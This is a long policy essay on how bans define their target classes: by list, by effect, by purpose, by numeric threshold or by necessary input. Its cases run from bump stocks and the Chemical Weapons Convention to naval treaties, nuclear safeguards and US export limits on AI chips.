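A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps one finger still on a ledge and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. The recoil from each shot throws the rifle back, which releases the trigger, and the forward push then bumps the trigger into the finger again. An early version, the Akins Accelerator, used a spring to push the rifle forward. ATF classified it as a machine gun, and an appeals court upheld that decision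 in 2009. Later versions had no spring, so the shooter pushed the rifle forward by hand, and ATF decided more than ten times that these were legal.

In October 2017 a gunman with bump stocks fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. ATF then reversed its position and in 2018 gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that ATF had no power to impose one and that only legislation could. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that ATF lacked this power, ruling 6–3 against the agency in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

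According to The Trace (2024), the main disagreement was over whether the statute concerns the shooter's pull or the gun's mechanism. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" as the physical movement of the trigger that fires the gun. With a bump stock, the trigger moves back and resets for every shot, so he counted each shot as a separate function. He added that the gun does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter has to keep pushing it forward with the right amount of force. He also thought ATF's reasoning was inconsistent, because ATF agreed that an ordinary rifle was not a machine gun even though a skilled shooter can bump fire one by hooking a finger through a belt loop.

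Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the function of a trigger is what it lets a shooter do. With a bump stock, one pull and a steady push produce continuous fire, just as one pull and steady pressure do with an M16, the army's automatic rifle. She cited the president of the National Rifle Association, who had proposed the phrase "single function of the trigger" to Congress in 1934 and used it interchangeably with "a single pull of the trigger". She also argued that courts should not read a law in a way that makes it easy to evade. Thomas answered that a law is not useless just because it covers less than its purpose might suggest, and that this one still covered every traditional machine gun.

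Sotomayor better explains what Congress was trying to stop. Even Justice Alito, who voted with the majority, wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a semiautomatic rifle with a bump stock. But Thomas's reading is natural if one looks at the trigger, and owners had relied for years on the same reading from ATF. The word "function" left unclear whether what mattered was the trigger's release of the hammer or the shooter's aim of firing a stream of bullets.

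The decision soon helped makers of another device, the forced reset trigger, which pushes the shooter's finger forward after each shot so that steady pressure fires the gun again. ATF had classified some of these triggers as machine guns, and Sotomayor warned that the majority's reading put those classifications in doubt. A month after the decision, a federal judge in Texas relied on *Cargill* to rule the triggers legal, and in May 2025 the Justice Department settled with their best-known maker and let it resume sales.

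### Assault weapons

In 1994 Congress tried to ban another kind of gun by name and appearance. The federal assault weapons ban named 18 models. It also covered any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a short list, such as a folding stock, a pistol grip or a bayonet mount. None of these makes a rifle fire faster. Manufacturers removed a feature or two and kept selling the rifles. The maker of the TEC-9, a pistol banned by name, sold a slightly altered version as the AB-10, short for "after ban".

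In a 2004 evaluation of the ban for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by 17 to 72 per cent in the cities he studied. But criminals had used these weapons in only 2 to 8 per cent of gun crimes before the ban, and their use of other guns with large magazines offset at least part of the fall. The law banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but people could keep and resell the tens of millions already in circulation. Koper could not credit the ban with any of the decline in gun violence in those years, and it expired in September 2004.

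In a 2020 article he argued that the magazine limit was the more promising half of the law. He estimated that such limits might reduce deaths in mass shootings by 11 to 15 per cent at most. Magazine size is a better proxy than a bayonet mount because it affects how many people someone can shoot without stopping to reload.

New Zealand chose a broader and simpler class in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He had bought semi-automatic rifles on a standard licence and fitted them with large magazines, although the law was supposed to reserve that combination for people with a special permit. Within four weeks Parliament banned almost all semi-automatic guns, with exceptions for low-powered .22 rifles with magazines of up to ten rounds and for shotguns with fixed magazines of up to five. A manufacturer cannot get round this ban by removing a bayonet mount,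 because the rifle would still reload itself. However, the ban also covers guns that farmers and hunters had used harmlessly.

New Zealand's government bought back more than 56,000 guns in 2019, but nobody knows what share of the total this was because the country had no register of most firearms. Mass shootings there are also too rare for a few years without one to show that the law works. It is clearer which guns the law covers, because an inspector can tell whether a gun reloads itself by looking at it.

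### When an effect test works better than a list

An effect test has the greatest advantage over a list when the effect is easy to measure. Rate of fire looks ideal by that standard, and Thomas pointed out that Congress could have used it. According to the dissent, an ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute from a semi-automatic rifle, and a professional about 180. A bump stock raises this to between 400 and 800, close to an M16's 700 to 950. A limit of 300 rounds a minute would separate ordinary semi-automatic fire from bump stocks and M16s, and anyone could check it with a timer.

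Belt-loop firing can approach the speed of some machine guns with no added equipment, so a ban on every rifle capable of 300 rounds a minute could cover most semi-automatic rifles. Legislators would do better to ban devices that raise the rate of fire, as some of the bills after Las Vegas proposed, though they would have to exempt minor improvements such as a smoother trigger. Drugs are harder to define by effect, because a laboratory test shows how a compound acts on cells or receptors, which is only a proxy for what it does to a person.

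An effect test also works only if courts read its words broadly. British judges did so with nitrous oxide, under an Act that does not punish ordinary users and under which prison sentences for supply averaged eight months in 2017. American judges had to decide whether people who had bought a legal accessory could face up to ten years in prison for keeping it. Harsher penalties strengthen the case for reading ambiguous words narrowly, so a legislature that wants a broad effect test may have to accept milder punishments.

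Britain's two drug laws complement each other well. The effect test covers a new drug immediately, and the government can add the drug to the stricter law once it has evidence of harm. Congress could similarly keep the 1934 definition and also name bump stocks and forced reset triggers. But bills to ban bump stocks had repeatedly stalled by the time *Cargill* was decided. When a court reads an effect test narrowly, the law doesn't cover a new device until the legislature adds it, just as under a list.

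## Bans defined by purpose: chemical and biological weapons

In *Cargill*, the judges kept to the words of the machine-gun law and found that it did not cover bump stocks. The first treaty against gas warfare failed in much the same way. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, made at The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (ICRC text).

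The wording of that promise left several loopholes. An army could spread gas without a projectile, add shrapnel to a gas shell so that spreading gas was no longer its sole object, or argue that tear gas was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious. The promise also lapsed as soon as a country that had not made it joined the war.

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened 5,730 steel cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), puts the amount at about 160 tonnes. The Germans had fired no projectile, and Prime Minister Asquith admitted to King George V that they had perhaps not broken the literal terms of the treaty. According to Hansard (1915), the record of Parliament, a junior war minister, Harold Tennant, told the House of Commons the same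 thing in May, but added that the treaty was "obviously" aimed at the gas and not at the means of spreading it.

Germany also appealed to the Declaration's purpose. The Evening Post's *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915), published in New Zealand in June, reported Germany's argument that the Declaration was meant to protect soldiers from gas shells they could not see coming or escape, and that a slowly drifting cloud was a different matter. The argument is poor, given what chlorine did to the men at Ypres, but the Declaration named a means without stating its purpose, so each side could supply the purpose that suited it.

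A second Hague rule, in the regulations on land warfare, banned poison and poisoned weapons. It did not mention projectiles, and on a plain reading it covered chlorine. But *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a summary by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders on his website The Trench, explains that "poison" had come to mean toxic substances found in nature during the nineteenth century. People used words like "asphyxiating" for the products of the chemical industry. The rule therefore had a narrower meaning than its wording suggests, and within five months Britain was releasing chlorine as well.

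### The Geneva Protocol

After the war, experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 doubted that anyone could define a class of forbidden gases. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* quotes their report, which found that "the kinds of gases and their effects on human beings" could not be a basis for limitation. They thought governments could not stop research into new gases or restrict the manufacture of existing ones that had growing peacetime uses. They would have banned gas attacks only on cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overruled its own experts, who wanted no restriction on gas, and the conference adopted a ban on all use in war. The ban never took effect because France objected to the same treaty's rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

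The question came up again in 1925 at a Geneva conference on the arms trade, which *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) follows almost day by day. The United States proposed to ban exports of gases intended for war. Delegates soon saw that customs officers could not tell a war gas from an industrial one, because they were often the same compound. Countries without a chemical industry also objected that an export ban would stop them from buying gas while their better-equipped neighbours went on making it.

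The conference therefore gave up on controlling trade and banned use instead, borrowing its wording from the Washington treaty. The Geneva Protocol condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of "analogous" liquids, materials and devices. This wording closed the gaps in the 1899 declaration by dropping "projectiles" and "sole object", adding "poisonous" to "asphyxiating", and using "other" and "analogous" to cover future inventions. Poland's General Sosnkowski persuaded the delegates to add bacteriological warfare, arguing that nobody who released a disease could confine it to the battlefield.

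The Protocol covered a broad class of weapons but banned only their use, so governments could still develop, make and stockpile gas. It bound its parties only towards one another, and many reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy broke the ban first. The "no gas" limit in the Second World War, which Schelling admired, therefore rested on threats of retaliation as well as on a clear line.

### The general purpose criterion

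A ban on possession had to solve the problem that customs officers had failed to solve. League of Nations committees worked on it for several years after 1925. Their answer, now called the general purpose criterion, first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s. The draft treaty failed, but the criterion became the core of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members.

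The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty, publishes its definitions. Under the OPCW text, deciding whether a tank of some chemical is a weapon takes three steps:

1. Ask whether the chemical is toxic, meaning that its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Ingredients for making a toxic chemical count too. If the answer is yes, the chemical is a weapon unless it passes both of the next steps.
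2. Ask what the holder intends it for. The treaty allows peaceful purposes such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.
3. Ask whether the type and quantity fit that purpose.

The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out that prohibition is the default for toxic chemicals and the permitted purposes are exceptions. A chemist who invents a new poison for an army has therefore made a chemical weapon, whatever the poison's structure and even if no one else has heard of it. Redesigning the molecule does not avoid the ban unless the result is non-toxic or intended for a permitted purpose.

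The third step addresses a weakness of the second: anyone can lie about their intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of a nerve agent, but it could not justify having ten tonnes. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and compare it with the stated use, so quantity serves as a proxy for intent. This check works best for chemicals with few lawful uses and worst for those that industry uses in large quantities.

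The treaty's drafters were more cautious about hardware, counting munitions and equipment as chemical weapons only if they were "specifically designed" for chemical attack. An ordinary crop sprayer filled with nerve agent is therefore not itself a chemical weapon, though the nerve agent is. The phrase recalls the "sole object" wording of 1899, but it weakens this treaty less because the ban on the chemical applies however the hardware was designed.

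The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, used the same approach two decades earlier. Article I forbids members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring microbes, other biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list diseases, and it covers toxins whatever their origin, including those synthesised in a laboratory rather than extracted from a plant. Because toxins are also chemicals, both treaties apply to them.

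### The schedules

The OPCW cannot inspect every building that contains something toxic. The chemical treaty therefore also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and ingredients with little or no other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. The treaty's annex expressly states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

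The two layers can give different answers about the same substance:

| Substance and holder | Chemical weapon? | On a schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine in a waterworks | No | No |
| Chlorine in a bomb | Yes | No |
| A little ricin in a medical laboratory | No | Yes |
| The Salisbury nerve agent in 2018 | Yes | No |
| The same agent in an assassin's hands today | Yes | Yes |
| Tear gas in a police store | No | No |
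| Tear gas fired at enemy soldiers | Yes | No |

Routine inspections are cooperative. According to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, inspectors check whether a declaration is accurate and do not act as investigators. Any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not, and the accused member may not refuse. No government requested one in the treaty's first twenty-five years, perhaps because they feared a diplomatic quarrel or the embarrassment if inspectors found nothing.

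Chlorine shows what a ban defined by purpose can do without a schedule of listed chemicals. The world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes a year, and industry produces as much as Germany released at Ypres in about a minute and a half. No system of declarations could detect a few missing cylinders. According to The Trench, the negotiators also thought that nobody would choose chlorine as a weapon again, and they left it off the schedules.

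Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The treaty already covered the attack because it bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Under a treaty that banned only listed chemicals, Syria could have argued that chlorine, which is commonly used to treat water, was not on the list. But the finding came almost five years after the attack, and the purpose test had given inspectors no way to identify the cylinders beforehand.

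### Novichok

The Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. Western governments knew of them by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments kept them out of the treaty negotiations because a public listing might have exposed intelligence sources and revealed a new kind of weapon to other countries. Lists of legal highs or plastics do not have this drawback. The general purpose criterion avoids the problem because it can ban an agent without describing it, and the Novichoks were illegal as weapons from the day the treaty took effect.

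In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected. Skripal, his daughter and two police officers fell ill. That summer a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing a Novichok. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed it on her wrists and died nine days later. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack. Russia denies involvement and denies ever having made Novichoks.

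Two rival proposals to extend Schedule 1 followed. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two large chemical families. Russia proposed a small subset of those families along with three other groups, including a class of nerve agents that the US Army had studied in the Cold War. Russia's subset of the two families covered seven molecules, whereas Kelle calculates in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the families in the joint proposal cover at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules.

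Russia and other critics of the joint proposal said that such wide families might include substances of fairly low toxicity. They probably do, as the fentanyl class does. But the OPCW's scientific advisers reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks, so scheduling a harmless related compound does almost no harm, and a listing leads to declarations and inspections rather than prison sentences. These differences make the case for a broad boundary much stronger here than it was for fentanyl.

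Russia eventually dropped one of its proposed groups of chemicals, after the OPCW's staff had found that it did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes a single fall of the gavel and a round of applause. The amendments were the first ever made to the schedules and took effect on 7 June 2020.

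Costanzi and Koblentz welcomed the amendment but found three gaps. One new entry names a single Novichok and leaves out its close relatives. Another family, which a Soviet whistleblower had described in print, is missing. The entry based on the American research covers only some agents of that type. Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing whole families throughout, so that nobody could make an unlisted variant.

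In August 2020, about ten weeks after the amendment took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was still not on the schedules. The OPCW reported that the agent shared structural features with two of the new entries. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, "no matter how long and sophisticated". He is right, but a better list might not have helped Navalny. States have to declare their own stocks, and a state that denies having any Novichok will not declare one just because it has been added to a schedule.

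The aftermath tested the treaty more severely than the chemistry did. The OPCW had a team ready to visit Russia, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally questioned Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. No member requested a challenge inspection. The purpose test had classified the weapon correctly in each of these cases, but governments still disagreed about who had used it.

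Kelle also writes that customs officers and other officials who are not chemists may be unable to tell whether a molecule belongs to a scheduled family, let alone what its owner means to do with it. They prefer lists of names, and software that recognises the families could help them. Even under a ban defined by purpose, much of the daily work depends on recognising substances.

### Riot control and sedatives

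A purpose test shifts the argument from the substance to its permitted purposes, of which law enforcement is the most disputed. Police may use tear gas on a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. This seemingly backwards rule protects soldiers from something civilians have to put up with, because soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or something worse, and may retaliate with something worse. Schelling's point about "some gas" applies here.

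The United States has long read the ban on battlefield tear gas narrowly, and a 1975 presidential order allows its forces to use riot-control agents in war for some defensive purposes, such as rescuing downed aircrew. In Ukraine, the dispute is over what happened. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line, but did not say who was responsible.

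Drugs that act on the brain are a more dangerous exception. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theatre, and Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs before storming the building. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drug. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, a term the treaty does not define. CBW Events says the treaty's ambiguities are "not there by accident", because negotiators needed them to agree on the whole text.

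The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in 2003 that a safe knock-out gas was unlikely to exist. The dose that puts everyone in a room to sleep is too close to the dose that kills some of them. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led a long campaign to rule out such gases. In December 2021 the OPCW's members voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. Russia voted against.

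The decision narrowed an exception without amending the treaty, which would have been much harder. It covers only aerosols, not other ways of giving the drugs, and a government that voted against it can argue that a majority cannot reinterpret a treaty for everyone. A broad ban with vague exceptions can attract nearly every country, but its members have to settle later what they agreed to.

### A ban without inspectors

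The biological treaty has the broad prohibition but no schedules, compulsory declarations or inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five governments have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, yet it expanded its germ-weapons programme around when the treaty took effect in 1975. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

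The Soviet programme violated Article I on any reading, so the problem was detection rather than the treaty's wording. Vaccine and weapons factories use much the same equipment, so satellite photographs could not establish which a site was. Nobody had a right to go in and ask about quantities.

It is less certain that inspectors would have caught it. The best evidence comes from Iraq, where UN inspectors had far greater powers after the 1991 Gulf War than any treaty would give them. They found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run a weapons programme. Article I implies this kind of quantity test, and it worked, but it took four years in a defeated country.

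Members of the biological treaty spent much of the 1990s drafting a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Both objections had some basis. Microbes multiply, so a small hidden sample can quickly become a large stock, and a declared quantity is less informative than it is for a chemical. Still, the biological treaty has no record comparable to that of the chemical treaty, whose inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, by July 2023.

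### Rules for pathogen research

Neither treaty does much to restrict dangerous research that has a peaceful purpose. Making a virus more dangerous in order to understand it or prepare a vaccine passes the test in Article I, even though the virus could escape or somebody could misuse the published results. Regulators of this work have had to define the class by something other than purpose, and American policy has gone back and forth between lists of pathogens and categories of experiment.

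The subject became urgent in 2011, when it emerged that two teams, one Dutch and one American, had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, the US government issued a policy that combined both methods. Federally funded research needed extra review if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and also fell into one of seven categories of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or harder to treat. Requiring both conditions kept the number of reviews small, but it excluded experiments on unlisted pathogens, however dangerous the experiments were, and the list included no coronaviruses.

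A separate framework in 2017 dropped the list only for projects likely to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It relied on officials to recognise such projects and refer them to a higher level, and they referred only a few.

In May 2024 the government published a policy to replace both. Its first category kept the combination of agents and experiments but greatly lengthened the list of agents. The second covered work on any pathogen, listed or not, that researchers could reasonably expect to produce or enhance a pandemic threat. A laboratory could check a table to see whether its work fell into the first category, but for the second it had to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had done. Using a list for familiar dangers and an effect test for new ones is sensible, and it resembles how Britain's two drug laws work together.

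The policy was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also stopped federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until the new policy was ready. The order defines such research without a list of agents, as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, in any of seven ways, and that could have significant consequences for society.

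The order's definition of the research it covers is broad and depends on what counts as a significant consequence. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years, so universities have good reason to stop even work the order was not meant to cover. In the summer of 2025 the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis, which infects millions of people a year and which researchers have to study in its dangerous forms to treat it. The deadline for a replacement policy passed that September without one, leaving laboratories with little guidance on which experiments they could continue without risking the penalty.

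## Classes defined by a number or a necessary input: warships, fissile material and AI chips

Thresholds appeal to lawmakers because people who distrust each other can take the same measurement and get the same answer, even for a product that nobody had thought of when they agreed on the number. A naval architect working under a limit of 10,000 tons only has to add up weights, while a biologist working under the 2025 order has to guess whether an experiment could have significant consequences for society.

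When a class is defined by a number, makers can build products that fall just below the threshold, and ordinary products can rise above it as technology improves. Governments can sometimes avoid both problems by controlling an input that every member of the class needs. For example, every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or uranium, whatever its design.

### The naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end an expensive race to build battleships. The treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a bore of 16 inches. It also capped each navy's total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built. They started no new battleships for ten years, apart from two that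 the treaty allowed Britain.

To separate battleships from other warships, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined a capital ship as any warship over 10,000 tons or with a gun over 8 inches. Aircraft carriers were excluded and had their own limits. Navies could build as many smaller ships as they liked. Most cruisers of the time were well under 10,000 tons, but within a few years the treaty's limit had become the standard cruiser design. All five navies bound by the treaty were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because admirals did not want to send smaller ships against ones built to the limit.

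The total tonnages of cruisers, destroyers and submarines were not limited until 1930, when Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit them in London. France and Italy stayed out of that part of the treaty. The new treaty also closed a gap in the rules for carriers. The 1922 treaty had counted a ship as a carrier only if it was over 10,000 tons, so Japan had designed the *Ryujo* at about 8,000.

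Japan designed new warships around the limits in the London treaty. The treaty set separate allowances for cruisers with guns above and below 6.1 inches. Japan had little allowance left for the larger guns, so it built the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, in turrets that it could later replace with 8-inch ones, as it did in 1939 and 1940. The treaty also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons. Japan tried to fit much of a destroyer's armament into torpedo boats of about that size, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934 because it was top-heavy.

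Some governments exceeded the limit. Japan's Myoko class and Italy's Zara class were supposed to be 10,000-ton cruisers, but both were overweight by a tenth or more. The treaties provided no inspectors, and a foreign attaché could count a ship's guns from the quayside but had no way to weigh it, so other governments could not measure for themselves whether it met the limit.

Japan ended the system for a different reason. Many of its naval officers resented an allowance three-fifths the size of the American one, and because the limits were stated in tons, the inequality was hard to disguise. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Britain, France and the United States had signed another treaty in 1936 with an "escalator" clause, which let them raise the limits if a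 country outside the treaty exceeded them. By 1938 they had used it to allow battleships of 45,000 tons. The clause, an early version of the automatic trigger that Gould and Van Loo recommend, worked as intended, but using it ended the limits.

### Supercomputers

Warships took years to build, so an allowance agreed in 1922 was still a meaningful limit in 1930. Computers changed much faster. The American limit on computer exports rose by a factor of 436 between 1991 and 2000, doubling about once a year on average, but the government sometimes left it unchanged for three years, according to the dates in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

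Between revisions, the rule covered some unlikely products. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, so Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. Foreign manufacturers were also selling faster machines by then, so the controls lost American companies sales without keeping much computing power from anyone.

Raising the limit could not solve the separate problem of clustering. The limit applied to a single machine, but the work of simulating a missile or a warhead can be split among many. In 1994 two researchers at NASA linked 16 ordinary processors into a cheap parallel computer called Beowulf, and other laboratories copied the idea. Suppose the limit is 7,000 million operations per second and ordinary machines manage 500 million each. A buyer who wants 10,000 million can order twenty machines, each far below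 the limit, and connect them. Passing data between the machines loses some speed, but the buyer can make up for it by ordering more.

The threshold makes more sense as a way to keep other countries a few years behind than as a measure of what a weapon designer needs. If 195 million operations per second was enough to be dangerous in 1991, it was still enough in 2000, when the government allowed 400 times as much. American scientists had designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s on machines far slower than either limit. A government has to raise the threshold regularly if it only wants to maintain a lead, but to keep a capability out of reach it has to leave the threshold fixed, even though it will eventually cover laptops.

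### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons are the best case for controlling an input. Every known nuclear weapon uses plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, tracks both materials. It measures them in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for material lost in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.

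Fissile material is easier to control than most inputs for several reasons. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and raising that share takes a plant with hundreds or thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are both radioactive, and inspectors can weigh them, seal them and collect traces of them on cotton swabs. Civilian demand for them is small, since most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Each bomb also takes its own few kilograms of material.

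Most importantly, the plutonium threshold does not need regular updating. Computers keep getting faster, but a bomb today needs about as much plutonium as one did in 1945. The 8-kilogram figure is arguably too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms and skilled designers can use less. But any error has stayed about the same for half a century, so inspectors can allow for it.

The 20 per cent line gives less protection than it appears to, because enrichment gets easier as it proceeds and there is less unwanted uranium to remove at each step. By the standard formula for the effort involved, a plant that has enriched uranium to 5 per cent has done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual weapons grade. At 20 per cent it has done about nine-tenths. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contained some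 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the inspectors lost track of the stockpile.

Nuclear material is harder to account for in large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. If inspectors could measure that flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would still be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. They therefore rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits as well as the plant's material accounts.

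The worst failures happened where nobody was accounting for the nuclear material. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and the IAEA did not inspect. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq let inspectors check its declared material while it worked on enrichment in buildings they had no right to enter. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to undeclared places, but countries can decline to sign it. North Korea accepted inspections in 1992 but was soon in dispute with the agency over how much plutonium it had made. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

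Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy worried in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme explain part of the difference. A government that wants a bomb also has to spend years acquiring a few kilograms of fissile material, which other governments know how to look for, and this gives them time to react.

Several researchers want to treat advanced computer chips in the same way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, "Chips for Peace", the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes that countries regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep the necessary hardware from countries that refuse to join. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development,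 and that software is hard to detect. Others warn that a club of chip-making countries would entrench its members' advantage. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy partly because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance.

AI chips share some of the features that make plutonium practical to control. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and those factories depend on machines from even fewer suppliers. But manufacturers sell millions of AI chips a year to ordinary businesses. A chip fits in a suitcase, does not set off a radiation detector, and can train one model after another. Its owner can also rent it remotely to someone in another country.

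### The lines around AI chips

The US measure of a chip's power is now called total processing performance, or TPP. It is the chip's theoretical maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

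The rule of October 2022 used an earlier version of this measure. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it with the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, without reducing their processing power. The Commerce Department took a year to control these chips. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* quotes a later warning from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

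In October 2023 the department replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily reported that the purpose was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Officials had evidently learned from the clusters of the 1990s. Cutting an H100 into four would not help a buyer, because each piece would have a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so the density would be unchanged.

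The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A designer who wanted to sell the most powerful uncontrolled chip could therefore aim for a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2.

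Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1 per cent below the threshold. Its silicon covers 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. A chip with that TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, so Nvidia had to make the chip nearly as large as it could and switch most of it off.

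| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Link speed, GB/s | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

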